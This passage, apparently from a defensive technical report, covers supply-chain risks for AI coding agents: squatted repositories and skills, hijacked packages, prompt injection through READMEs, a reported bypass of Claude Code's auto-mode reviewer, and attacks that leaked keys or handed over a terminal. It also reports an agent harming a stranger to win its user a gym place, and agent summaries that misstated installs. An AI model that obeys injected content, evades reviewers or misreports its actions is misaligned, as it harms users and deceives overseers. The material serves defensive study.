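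The scenarios also weren't mainly about installing software. They involved harms such as data theft, financial fraud and stolen login details, and many used a web browser that Trajectory Labs had connected to both products. The test didn't include the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the result, which Anthropic acknowledges could change the outcome.

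Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved prompt injection for Claude but remained doubtful. Later that month, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) relayed a report by Johann Rehberger, a well-known prompt injection researcher, of an attack through downloaded code that got past auto mode about 80% of the time. In a few cases, auto mode's reviewer stopped the agent from shutting down the harmful code.

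The fixed set of 72 scenarios suggests that attacks written with an older Claude model in mind rarely work on the newer ones. But Rehberger, an expert, looked for a weakness in the current system and found one. Anyone who publishes a malicious package can do the same, so the zero from Trajectory Labs shouldn't reassure somebody whose agent downloads code from strangers.

### What a reviewer can tell about a download

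The limits on what Anthropic's reviewer receives make downloads especially hard to check. Anthropic admits that when an agent acts on a name the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. Anthropic's example is the name of a computing job, but a repository's owner raises the same problem. The user mentions only "librepods", the command includes an owner, and the reviewer doesn't receive the search results that could confirm that owner.

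OpenAI's reviewer does receive results from the agent's tools, so it could notice that the address in a command doesn't match any search result. It is also more exposed to hostile text in those results. Neither company has published a test of whether its reviewer catches wrong owners or invented package names.

Claude Code offers a way around the problem by letting a program that runs after a tool call attach a note for the reviewer, which treats the note as information from the harness. A company could use the note to pass on facts its other checks have gathered, such as whether the address came from a search and when the project first appeared. The note should contain only facts from the harness's own records or the registry, because text copied from a README would bring back the risk that Anthropic removed.

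Anthropic's default rules can also let bad packages through. They block commands that download code and immediately run it, but allow the agent to install packages listed in the project's own files. This is sensible for a project the user wrote, but a stranger's project could list a hijacked release or an invented package name. The reviewer therefore doesn't replace a pre-install check. A company with a private registry should also name it in the settings so that the reviewer blocks installs that bypass it for a public one.

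*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a different design, in which the reviewer judges a command's effects as well as its text. The harness runs the command first and records its effects. A model then receives this record along with the command, the user's task and the history. If the model allows the command, the harness keeps the results. If the model blocks it, the agent gets a reason and an instruction to find a safer alternative.

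For "python3 setup.py", a trial run could reveal what the command's text leaves out, for example, that the script opened a file of passwords. The reviewer is also instructed to look for changes that take effect later, such as at the next start-up, and not to treat a clean report as proof of safety, since code can behave well on its first run. The harness must also keep the trial run from sending anything out.

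Anthropic still recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, which covers most downloads. Given how the testers performed, switching a whole session to manual approval would probably make things worse, because the one request that matters would arrive among dozens of routine ones. It makes more sense to leave the automated reviewer on and add an "ask" rule for the few commands that first run a new project's code. Anthropic says such a rule makes the agent ask the human even in auto mode.

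## Limiting what the code can do once it runs

Every check described so far determines whether code may run, and each is sometimes wrong. A search can lead to the wrong project, a newly hijacked release can pass every fixed test, and both people and automated reviewers let some dangerous commands through. When harmful code does run, the damage depends on what it can access.

The operating system can enforce limits on a program while it runs. Anthropic notes that these limits hold even if a command does more than its name suggests, which is the risk in approving a command like "python3 setup.py". The operating system can stop the script from opening a password file even if nobody has read the script. The measures below start with a single setting in the package installer and end with changes to how the whole machine stores files.

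### Switching off install scripts

GitHub explains that attackers like install scripts because the scripts can steal credentials immediately, without waiting for a program to load the package. In the axios attack of March 2026, the hijacked release pulled in a second package whose install script put a remote-control program on the machine (Nesbitt, 2026, *npm's defaults are bad*). Robert, a technical blogger, describes a campaign in June that used the same method with 57 Mastra packages and more than 286 malicious versions.

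Very few packages need install scripts, so switching them off causes little disruption. Nesbitt says most of the packages that do need them are add-ons that compile C or C++ code on the user's machine. pnpm made the change in January 2025, eighteen months before npm. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that npm now also skips the compilation it used to start automatically for these add-ons. NanoClaw, one of the assistants in the ClawHub tests, allows install scripts for only three packages on its host.

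An npm installation may appear to succeed even when a package won't work, because npm silently skips unapproved scripts and lists them at the end. An agent that later finds the broken package can repair it by approving the script, so the harness should treat npm's approval command as a request to run new code.

Cloned projects expose two gaps in the default. It covers only dependencies' scripts, so a stranger's project can still run its own install scripts when the agent installs it. npm also records approvals in the project's package.json file and recommends sharing that file with the rest of the code, so a cloned repository can arrive with its author's approvals already filled in. A well-designed harness would clear them before installing anything. Even with both gaps closed, a package's code still runs when a program loads it.

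### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a program its own set of files but shares the core of the host's operating system. A virtual machine also has its own operating system, which separates it more strongly from the host. Either one can keep downloaded code away from the user's home folder and other projects. Deleting the container or virtual machine after the task also removes any program the code left inside it to run later.

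A sandbox restricts only the parts of an agent that run inside it. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* explains that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not file tools or the helper programs the agent starts. A container or virtual machine can hold the whole agent. Anthropic doesn't consider the shell sandbox enough on its own for fully unattended runs.

Isolation also interferes with ordinary work. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 41 involved a sandbox that was too strict for the task or too loose to prevent the harm. Sandboxes blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. Some harnesses then offered to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers led users to turn it off. Librepods would also be awkward to isolate, because it communicates with headphones over Bluetooth, which a container can't normally access. Anthropic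 calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, and offers its automated reviewer partly as an alternative.

The container protects only what is outside it. Suppose a developer starts a fresh container for librepods and passes in a GitHub access token so that the agent can save its work. A malicious setup script can read the token and send it to a stranger within seconds. Deleting the container afterwards doesn't help, because the token keeps working until it expires or is revoked. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also warns that if Codex runs in a development container with Codex's own sandbox switched off, a malicious project can take anything inside the container, including the Codex credentials.

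### Keeping credentials out of reach

The simplest remedy is to start the container without any passwords, tokens or cloud keys. The agent can still read a project, build it and run most of its tests, but anything that requires logging in will fail, such as downloading private packages, pushing changes or deploying to a cloud service.

Codex's cloud version installs packages in a setup phase, which has network access and any secrets the user has configured. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent has no internet access by default. This protects the secrets from whatever the agent does later, but not from a hijacked package whose install script runs during setup, when both the secrets and the network are available. The packages therefore need checking before setup begins.

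Another approach lets code use a credential without holding it. The code receives a placeholder, and a program outside the container replaces it with the real value in requests to approved addresses. Claude Code offers this as an option, but on a Mac it blocks masked credential files entirely, so programs that log in with those files stop working. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the user's GitHub token stays outside the virtual machine, and the agent gets a more limited credential.

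A stolen placeholder is useless elsewhere, but malicious code can still make requests with it while the agent is running. If the underlying token can delete repositories, so can the code. The token therefore also needs narrow permissions, ideally limited to one repository and the duration of the task.

Claude Code also has no built-in list of credential files to block. It restricts only the files and variables that the user or company names, so users have to remember which credentials they have. Spira and colleagues put fake OpenAI and Gemini keys in their test machines' environments, and scripts in the planted repository sent them out from several coding assistants. Keys like these are often stored in a settings file inside the project folder, which the agent normally has permission to read.

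### Limiting outgoing connections

Turning off the network stops code from sending out the data it reads, fetching a second program or giving an outsider control of the terminal. But an agent usually needs the network to set up a project, so most products let the user choose which addresses to allow.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has a firewall with a recommended list that allows package downloads. According to GitHub's *Customize the firewall*, when the firewall blocks a request, the agent's proposed code change gets a warning that shows the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. An unexpected address soon after a new package arrives would be a useful sign of a bad download. An older version of the guide, *Customize the agent firewall*, says the firewall has important limitations and covers only some processes.

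Limiting a sandbox to a list of permitted addresses can also break connections to those addresses. In Claude Code's sandbox, most database clients can't connect to a permitted address because they open their own connections instead of using the program that does the filtering. The usual fix is to run these clients outside the sandbox.

Any permitted address could also be used to send data out. Cursor tells its customers to permit only the exact Amazon storage address that its cloud agents use for uploads, because a wildcard would open all the storage in that Amazon region, including any that an attacker rents. Permitting all of github.com has the same weakness. Anthropic's *Secure deployment* warns that an agent with broad credentials for a permitted site may be able to send data out through that site.

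A filter that inspects each request can set narrower limits. When Claude Code runs on the web, Anthropic sends the agent's git traffic through a program that checks the login token, branch and destination repository. The agent can then push work to the user's repository but not to a stranger's.

For a new project, it is often simpler to download everything with install scripts off, then disconnect the network before the first run. That run may fail if the project downloads more files as it starts, but the failure shows the user which addresses the code tries to reach.

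### Changes that users can review or undo

Network limits don't stop code from deleting or overwriting files. Zhong and colleagues classified 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, and found that 44% involved overwriting, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. Most of these reports concern agents' mistakes. Someone who plants malicious code is more likely to want passwords than to destroy files, so being able to undo changes probably helps less with bad downloads than these figures suggest.

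Git is the usual way to undo an agent's damage. OpenAI advises Codex users to work on a separate branch, commit often and review the changes, and Codex recommends read-only mode in folders without version control. But git doesn't track files outside the repository, where 42% of the harm in Zhong's reports occurred. It also omits files the user has set it to ignore, which often include the sensitive ones. And it keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

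Zhong's YoloFS system covers these cases by holding back file changes until the user accepts them. The agent can undo its own changes but can't accept them on the user's behalf. YoloFS hardly interfered with routine work, since agents completed 99% of 112 tasks both with and without it. However, it runs only on Linux, and somebody has to review the changes at the end. It also can't reverse what the code does elsewhere, such as deleting records from an online database.

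### Code that leaves the container

Most agents work on a project folder that the user keeps. If code in the container can write to that folder, its changes remain after the container is deleted. Some files are especially risky because other programs run them automatically. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, never lets the agent write to git's own folder, because scripts there would later run outside the sandbox. Codex also makes that folder read-only, along with Codex's own settings. Claude Code's sandbox protects a longer list of paths, and Anthropic recommends reviewing the writable folders after an unattended run.

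Protecting those files doesn't make the rest of the project safe. Suppose an agent tries out a new package in an empty container, the tests pass, and the agent adds the package to a company's project. A colleague approves the one-line change to a dependency file. The package then runs on every developer's machine and on the build server, which may hold the credentials for publishing the company's software. It can do far more damage there than in the container, even though the container worked as intended.

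The clean trial run is also weak evidence that the package is safe. A program that searches for cloud keys finds none in an empty container and may do nothing noticeable. So the package still needs its pre-install check before anyone merges the change, and the build server needs its own limits. GitHub's first recommendation for build systems is to remove long-lived credentials, which supply-chain attackers look for so they can spread to other projects.

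### NanoClaw's reply to the squatting study

NanoClaw runs its agents in containers, so it is a good test of how far isolation helps. Spira's two attacks through a malicious skill, one leaking the conversation and the other giving an outsider control of the terminal, both worked on it every time. NanoClaw replied on 23 May 2026 that this wasn't a vulnerability in its design. Its design assumes that anyone who gains access to an agent can take all of that agent's data. The container is meant to protect the host machine and the other agents, and the attack had stayed inside it.

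NanoClaw's *Security model* documentation, last updated in September, assumes that prompt injection will eventually succeed. The container has no access to the user's home folder or login keys, and access to any additional folder depends on a list that the agent can't change. The real API keys stay in a vault on the host. The agent can read its own configuration but not rewrite it, and it needs a human's approval to add packages to its container. This greatly reduces the risk for somebody who would otherwise run an assistant directly on a laptop that stores their passwords.

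According to the same page, a hijacked agent can still read and destroy its whole workspace, send messages to anyone it normally contacts, and use the services its credentials unlock. It can also write instructions into its own memory, where they affect later sessions. Deleting the container doesn't remove those instructions, because the workspace and memory persist. Agents in the same group share one workspace, so an attack on one session can reach files from the others.

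A container also confines code better than it confines data. It can't protect a conversation that has already reached an attacker's server, and that conversation may include medical questions or business plans. The container also doesn't protect other people from the user's machine. Spira and colleagues were concerned about botnets, large groups of hijacked computers that attackers use together, for instance to flood a website with traffic. A container with an internet connection can still be part of a botnet.

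NanoClaw offers a network lockdown that forces all traffic through its vault's gateway. It is off by default because it breaks programs that can't use the gateway. Turning it on would probably make it harder for an outsider to keep control of the terminal, but an ordinary web request might still leak a conversation unless the gateway's rules blocked it.

NanoClaw's claim that its isolation worked is therefore fair, but a user who asked for Skill Vetter and got a stranger's code has still lost whatever was in that agent's workspace. How much that is depends on what the user put there. NanoClaw advises against putting an agent that talks to strangers in the same group as a code repository and deployment credentials. By the same logic, a new skill should first run in a group with nothing valuable in it.

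### What three coding agents do by default

Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents. Codex and Cursor had a sandbox on by default; Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot offered one as an option; and OpenCode had none. The details below come from the companies' documentation, including Cursor's *Run Modes*, as it stood between May and October 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine | Cursor |
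|---|---|---|---|
| Shell sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On | On for commands that can work within it |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | Project folder and temporary files | Project folder and temporary files | Project folder and temporary files |
| Network in the sandbox | No addresses permitted at first | Off | Off |
| When a command needs more access | It may run outside, usually after approval or automated review | Codex asks for approval | It may run outside after automated review |

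These defaults restrict writing more than reading. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer, including credential files, and Cursor's also lets them read the file system. A malicious script could therefore read a saved password, but it couldn't send it anywhere until the user permitted an address that the attacker can also use.

Claude Code's sandbox also needs some settings changed before anyone can rely on it. If the sandbox can't start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. A company can make Claude Code refuse to start instead, and can stop commands that fail in the sandbox from running outside it. A downloaded repository's settings can loosen some of the sandbox's limits unless an administrator has made the sandbox compulsory.

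In Cursor, commands on the user's list of permitted commands run outside the sandbox, so a broad entry for Python also lets the next project's setup script run outside it.

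## Combining the controls, and who has to supply them

A sandbox limits the damage from a bad download but doesn't prevent the download. Each of the other controls stops some kinds of bad downloads and lets others through. In the table, "catches" means that a well-configured control should stop most cases, "partly" that it stops some cases or only limits the harm, and "misses" that it stops few or none. The marks are rough judgments, because nobody seems to have tested all seven controls on the same set of downloads.

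| Bad download | Search first | Pre-install check | Thin-history warning | Waiting period | Human approval | Automated reviewer | Sandbox | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | Catches | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | A search supplies the name the model doesn't know |
| Right name, wrong source | Partly | Catches | Misses | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | An approved list excludes unfamiliar registries |
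| Hijacked release | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches | Misses | Misses | Partly | Only the newest files are bad, and others usually find them within days |
| Version with a known flaw | Misses | Catches | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Partly | The problem shows up only in a database of flaws |

No single control catches all four kinds of bad code. The pre-install check works best against two of them, but it misses hijacked releases, which reach even careful users through the proper source. The sandbox limits all four kinds to some extent because it restricts any code that runs inside it, but it takes effect only once the bad code is running.

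The search, the pre-install check and the waiting period together catch every kind of problem, and none of them depends on somebody paying attention at the right moment, so they are the controls to set up first. Human approval and the automated reviewer are more useful for cases the fixed controls don't resolve, such as a project name that several projects share.

Some malicious downloads would get past every control except the sandbox. One example is a squatter's package with a plausible name, a few months of history and malware that no scanner recognises. Another is a backdoor that a patient attacker adds to a genuine project, as happened with XZ Utils.

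### Why two layers catch less than expected

It is tempting to estimate the effect of two layers by multiplying their miss rates. In the study of 1,053 testers, the automated reviewer missed 11.0% of the dangerous commands and the testers missed 86.4%. Multiplying the two gives 9.5%, which would be the share that both missed if their errors were independent. Anthropic also published how far the two overlapped, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

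| | Testers blocked it | Testers approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together they caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. With independent errors, the testers would have caught the same share of the reviewer's 116 misses as of all the commands:

```
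expected = 116 x (143 / 1,053) = about 16
actual   = 6
```

The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred such studies. The likely reason is that some dangers are hard for both a person and a model to see in a command's text, so both can miss the same commands even though neither knows the other's answer.

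The calculation treats the testers as a second layer behind the reviewer, but in the study they judged a stream of ordinary requests. Someone who saw only a few doubtful cases a day might do better. For downloads, though, the two layers could miss more of the same cases, because neither a person nor a model can spot a wrong owner from the command alone.

Two controls are less likely to miss the same attacks when they rely on different facts. In Santos-Grueiro's collection of 41 malicious releases, a one-day wait missed five. The pnpm rule about weaker evidence of origin caught all five, although it flagged only 17 of the 41 and would have caught about two of the five if the controls' errors were independent. The five came from only two packages, so luck may have played a part, but an attacker can get either a release's age or its signed evidence right and still get the other wrong. A second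 model that reads the same command probably adds less protection than a program that looks up the project's creation date.

### One developer at a keyboard

A developer at a keyboard knows which project they meant, which no program can know for certain. A sensible setup saves their attention for that question:

- a search before every download, showing the owner, age and star count of each result,
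- a pre-install check that runs before each install command,
- a three-day waiting period, written out in the installer's settings,
- an automated reviewer, with an "ask" rule for the first run of a new project's code,
- a container that holds no passwords or access keys.

The three-day wait is a compromise. It would have kept out as many of the malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's collection as a seven-day wait, and developers who want a new feature notice each extra day. The "ask" rule should produce about one question per new project, few enough to read properly.

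A developer with only ten minutes should start with the waiting period, because it takes one line of configuration and applies to every ordinary install from the registry, including those the developer never sees. The container comes next, because it gives some protection against every kind of bad download. The search is harder to arrange, since few harnesses offer a download tool that checks addresses. Until more do, the developer can paste the full link from the project's own website.

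### An unattended build system

A build system usually runs with nobody present to approve a download, and it often holds the credentials for publishing a company's software. It also rarely needs a package that nobody has used before. It should therefore install only the exact versions in a reviewed lockfile and reject everything else. An agent that needs a new package can leave a request for someone to review in the morning and continue with other work.

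The waiting period can be longer here, perhaps seven days, because nobody is at the machine waiting for the newest release. Urgent security fixes still need an exemption for the exact version. The build should be able to reach only the package source and the few other network addresses it needs.

The publishing credentials belong in a separate job that receives the finished files and runs no downloaded code. Otherwise a hijacked package could use the build to publish malicious versions of the company's own software. Each build should also start in a new environment. *Securing Agentic Workflows*, Dartmouth's guide for developers, warns that long-running sandboxes accumulate old dependencies, scripts and cached tokens, which make them attractive to attackers.

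An automated reviewer can add another layer, but the lockfile and network limits should be strict enough that the build doesn't depend on it. Repeated refusals are a reason to end the run and keep the records for someone to examine.

### An organisation with its own mirror

A package mirror is a server that keeps an organisation's own copies of outside packages, so staff and agents install from it instead of a public registry. There, the organisation can run the name, source and version tests once for everybody and delay new releases, out of the agents' reach.

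This works only if the network blocks direct connections to public registries. Otherwise, an agent that can't find a package on the mirror may fetch it elsewhere. Repositories and skills need separate arrangements, because a package mirror doesn't normally cover them. The organisation could keep reviewed copies of the ones its staff use most and send requests for others to a person.

A mirror moves the decision about a new package from the developer to a small team that can take ten minutes over it. If ten developers want the same package, the team handles one request instead of ten. But the team has to answer quickly, because developers who wait a week are more likely to look for a way around the queue.

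When the checks are centralised, one wrong decision affects every machine. But the mirror's records list the machines that fetched each release, so if a release turns out to be malicious, the organisation can withdraw it and find those machines the same day. This is much harder when everybody installs directly from npm.

### Testing with harmless planted cases

Real attacks are too rare to show how well a gate works, so evaluators can use planted cases, which are harmless downloads or requests that a control ought to stop. Anthropic's tester study, which changed only the displayed text, is a model for testing human approval this way.

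Shan's use of forged signatures in disposable offline containers is a useful design for automated controls. An organisation can do the same with an empty package under a misspelled name, a dependency with a published flaw, or an hour-old release.

Planted packages should stay on a server the organisation controls. On a public registry, strangers might install them, as the downloads of the empty react-codeshift package suggest, and a company testing its own gates seldom needs to take that risk. Spira and colleagues did publish test copies, with an ethics board's approval, but filled them with the genuine project's contents so that anybody who downloaded one by accident got what they wanted. They also kept the repository private between experiments and deleted it at the end.

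The cases differ between the three setups:

- A lone developer can keep a small script that asks the agent for a fixed set of planted packages, and run it after every update to the agent. Measuring their own attention is harder, because they know what they planted, unless the harness inserts a case at a random time.
- For a build system, the planted cases can be a package missing from the lockfile, a file whose fingerprint doesn't match, and a harmless script that tries to contact the company's own test server. Each should produce a refusal and an entry in the log, and the request for the missing package should reach somebody by morning.
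- With a mirror, the tests should include an attempt to install directly from a public registry, which ought to fail. The organisation can also declare a harmless release malicious and time how long it takes to find every machine that has it.

If a control stops all of 30 planted cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 cases. Testing agents on that many is affordable. Shan's trials cost about 10 cents each with Claude Sonnet 5 and a dollar each with Claude Fable 5, so 300 would cost about $30 with Sonnet or $300 with Fable.

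Tests on people take longer, because planted requests have to be rare enough that nobody is expecting them. If each member of a 20-person team gets one planted request a month, the team produces 240 results a year, enough to tell a catch rate of 15% from one of 50%. Staff should know that these tests happen, but not when.

To measure false alarms, the tests also need legitimate cases that look suspicious, such as a real package whose name differs by one letter from that of a famous one.

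### What to log

Four figures show whether a gate is working:

| Figure | How to count it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | Planted bad cases that got through, as a share of all planted bad cases of that kind | Any kind of bad download that nothing catches |
| False alarms | Legitimate actions that a control refused, as a share of all legitimate actions | A growing list of exemptions |
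| Requests per day | Approval requests that each person receives | Sessions with around 50 requests, where testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands |
| Time per decision | The median, and the share of answers within three seconds | Many answers too quick for anybody to have read the request |

The three-second limit is a guess, but people in Hossain's experiment spent a median of 16 seconds on even the short requests. Misses should be counted separately for each kind of bad download, because an average catch rate of 75% could mean that a control always catches three kinds and never catches the fourth.

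False alarms are the hardest to count, because an agent often works around a refusal without anyone noticing. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions in auto mode included a refusal by the reviewer. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but nobody can tell from that figure alone how many of the refusals were right. Someone would have to check a sample of them, perhaps 50 a month, to find out.

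The figures should come from the harness's records of commands and connections, not from the agent's account. In 998 of Shan's 2,114 trials, the agent ran an install command but said in its closing summary that the software wasn't installed. Many of these summaries were presumably accurate, since most install commands in the study failed, but an installation can run some of a package's code before it fails. Each entry should also include the versions of the harness and the model.

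### What deployers cannot do alone

An organisation can set rules and run tests, but it depends on the harness's maker for the hooks that let it run its own programs there. Shan concludes that verification has to be part of the harness, because neither the models nor the approval step provided it. A deployer can attach a pre-install check to Claude Code because Anthropic built a hook for it. Without such a hook, the deployer would have to put the check on the network or the mirror.

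Deployers also can't control who registers a misleading name. Spira and colleagues suggest that platforms reserve the names that models are likely to invent and redirect them to the genuine project. This looks easy to do on ClawHub. In their test of 14 skills, all 127 failed requests apparently led to one unregistered identifier per skill, so 14 reserved names would have covered them. ClawHub could start with its most popular skills.

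Reserving invented names would be harder on GitHub. In the memory test, the models gave 1,616 different addresses, of which only 18 were both free to register and common to at least two models. Reserving 18 names is easy, but anyone could still register the names that only a single model invents. Every new model and popular project would also add to the list, and GitHub would be withholding account names that real people might want.

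The five models in Churilov's study invented 2,282 package names. A registry could easily reserve the 104 that all five produced, but it would have to decide how many of the others to reserve.

Other wrong names are already taken, as "haystack" is. In September 2026, Schipper looked up four names from a recent paper's examples of invented packages, and all four existed on PyPI as other projects. PyPI can't reserve a name that somebody legitimately owns. It could show a notice on the package's page, but an agent that installs from the command line wouldn't see it.

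Spira and colleagues also propose that GitHub allow each repository name only once across the site. That would stop a squatter from publishing a second librepods, but it would be very disruptive. Programmers often contribute to a project by making a copy under their own account, usually with the same name, and thousands of unrelated projects have names like "website" or "notes". Whoever registered a name first would also keep it, even if users had someone else in mind, and npm and PyPI still have squatters although they already require unique names.

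A narrower measure is to protect the labels that identify official publishers. On npm and ClawHub, a package name can begin with a scope, a prefix that shows who published it. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* describes 23 plugins that carried ClawHub's own official scopes but belonged to unrelated accounts. According to HEAL Security, all 23 ran code in the agent's environment, and some could make payments. The security company Manifold reported them on 17 June 2026. Within two days ClawHub had unlisted them all and set up a process for disputing names.

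The plugins may not have been malicious, but a deployer's approved list would probably have let them in either way, because such lists are meant to admit packages from official scopes. Only the registry could check who owned the scope, and that check takes little work compared with reserving thousands of names.

### How the companies answered

Spira and colleagues reported their findings to the companies involved before publishing. Eight of the replies, all from 2026, were as follows:

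| Company | Date | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 4 February | Not a security risk in GitHub, where anybody may create a repository under a free name. Outside its bug-bounty programme. |
| Cline | 4 March | The risk exists whenever people use language models. Will consider warnings or guardrails. |
| Cursor | 23 March | Not eligible for a bounty, because the programme excludes prompt injection, including requests to clone an untrusted repository. |
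| Google | 22 April | Filed a bug with the product team, which will decide whether it needs a fix. |
| OpenAI | 6 May | The content of prompts and answers is out of scope unless it has a further, verifiable effect on the security of a covered service. |
| OpenClaw | 6 May | Out of scope, because the attack depends on a trusted operator installing the attacker's skill. |
| Anthropic | 7 May | Closed the report. The programme excludes invented names and dependency hijacking, and the agents belonged to other companies. |
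| ClawHub | 16 May | Agreed that invented names are a supply-chain risk. Considering reserved names, stricter checks on similar names, and a search before each install. |

Five of the eight said the problem wasn't covered by their security policy or their bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report security flaws in a company's own products. xAI did the same and referred the researchers to its safety team. NanoClaw replied that the attack had stayed inside its container, which is how the container is meant to work.

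GitHub attributes the problem to the agents, Anthropic points to the companies that make them, and Cursor's rules treat it as a request to run untrusted code. Most of these answers are reasonable individually, since GitHub did deliver the repository that the agent asked for and Anthropic didn't make the agents in the study. Together, they leave the user, who typed only "clone librepods", to deal with a mistake they can't easily see.

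OpenClaw's answer is the least convincing. Under its policy, a skill is trusted because the operator chose to install it, but in the study the operator had asked for a different skill.

A vendor that refuses to pay a bounty may still fix the problem. In one test, Cursor's command-line agent searched far more often in April than in January, though nothing indicates that the disclosure caused the change. Anthropic's bounty team also gave the researchers another address for reports about model behaviour, but they had received no reply when they wrote.

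ClawHub's reply goes furthest, but ClawHub also defends its marketplace, saying that registering a misleading name isn't enough for an attack because automated reviews and scans block malicious releases. Spira and colleagues published only harmless skills, so they didn't test those scans. However, they cite another study that found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, which suggests that the scans miss many of them.

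### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May. The guidance lists squatting among the risks of agents, meaning malicious tools published under legitimate or similar names. Its recommendations include:

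- a trusted registry of outside components, and an approved list of tools and versions,
- several overlapping layers of security, so that no single control has to hold,
- human approval for actions where mistakes are costly, with the designers or operators, not the agent, deciding which actions those are,
- records of which tools the agent used and what it retrieved, kept where the agent can't change them.

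This fits the setup with a mirror well. However, the guidance doesn't give error rates or cover waiting periods, and its advice to make sure components are up to date can conflict with a wait. An organisation can follow both by treating the newest release that has passed the waiting period as up to date, and exempting security fixes from the wait.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts more weight on isolation. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency warns against relying only on safeguards built into the model or the agent's framework. For riskier uses, it recommends sandboxes and a network that blocks connections by default. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the NCSC describes four levels of network restriction, ranging from unlimited access to a locally run model with no outside connection. An agent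 that downloads packages can't work at the strictest level unless someone has already copied them into its environment.

Official advice on human approval is harder to follow. In August, after an agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to get its user a place, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to keep a human reviewing and approving agents' actions. Given how rarely Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands, a person who reviews every action will probably miss most of the bad ones. Dartmouth's guide fits the evidence better. It warns that approving everything becomes a habit and recommends saving human review for unusual or risky actions.

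Defra, the UK's environment department, tells its developers to scan all dependencies in AI-written code and to look up unfamiliar packages in a service such as deps.dev. It also suggests adding a line like "Use secure and up-to-date dependencies" to the prompt. This reminder probably does little, since general security reminders had no effect on the use of flawed versions in Bagmar and Saraf's tests.

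The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, spreads responsibility for agents across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and concludes that none of them alone can make agents secure. It also lists agent supply chains among the areas where good practice is still being researched. This fairly describes the replies to Spira and colleagues, but it doesn't settle who should act first.

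NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) covers what happens when an agent breaks its limits. Its ten voluntary practices include testing the monitors and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers. The document defines a control incident as one in which neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent's action. An agent that follows a malicious README falls outside this definition because an attacker directed it, so a deployer's incident plan needs to cover that case as well.
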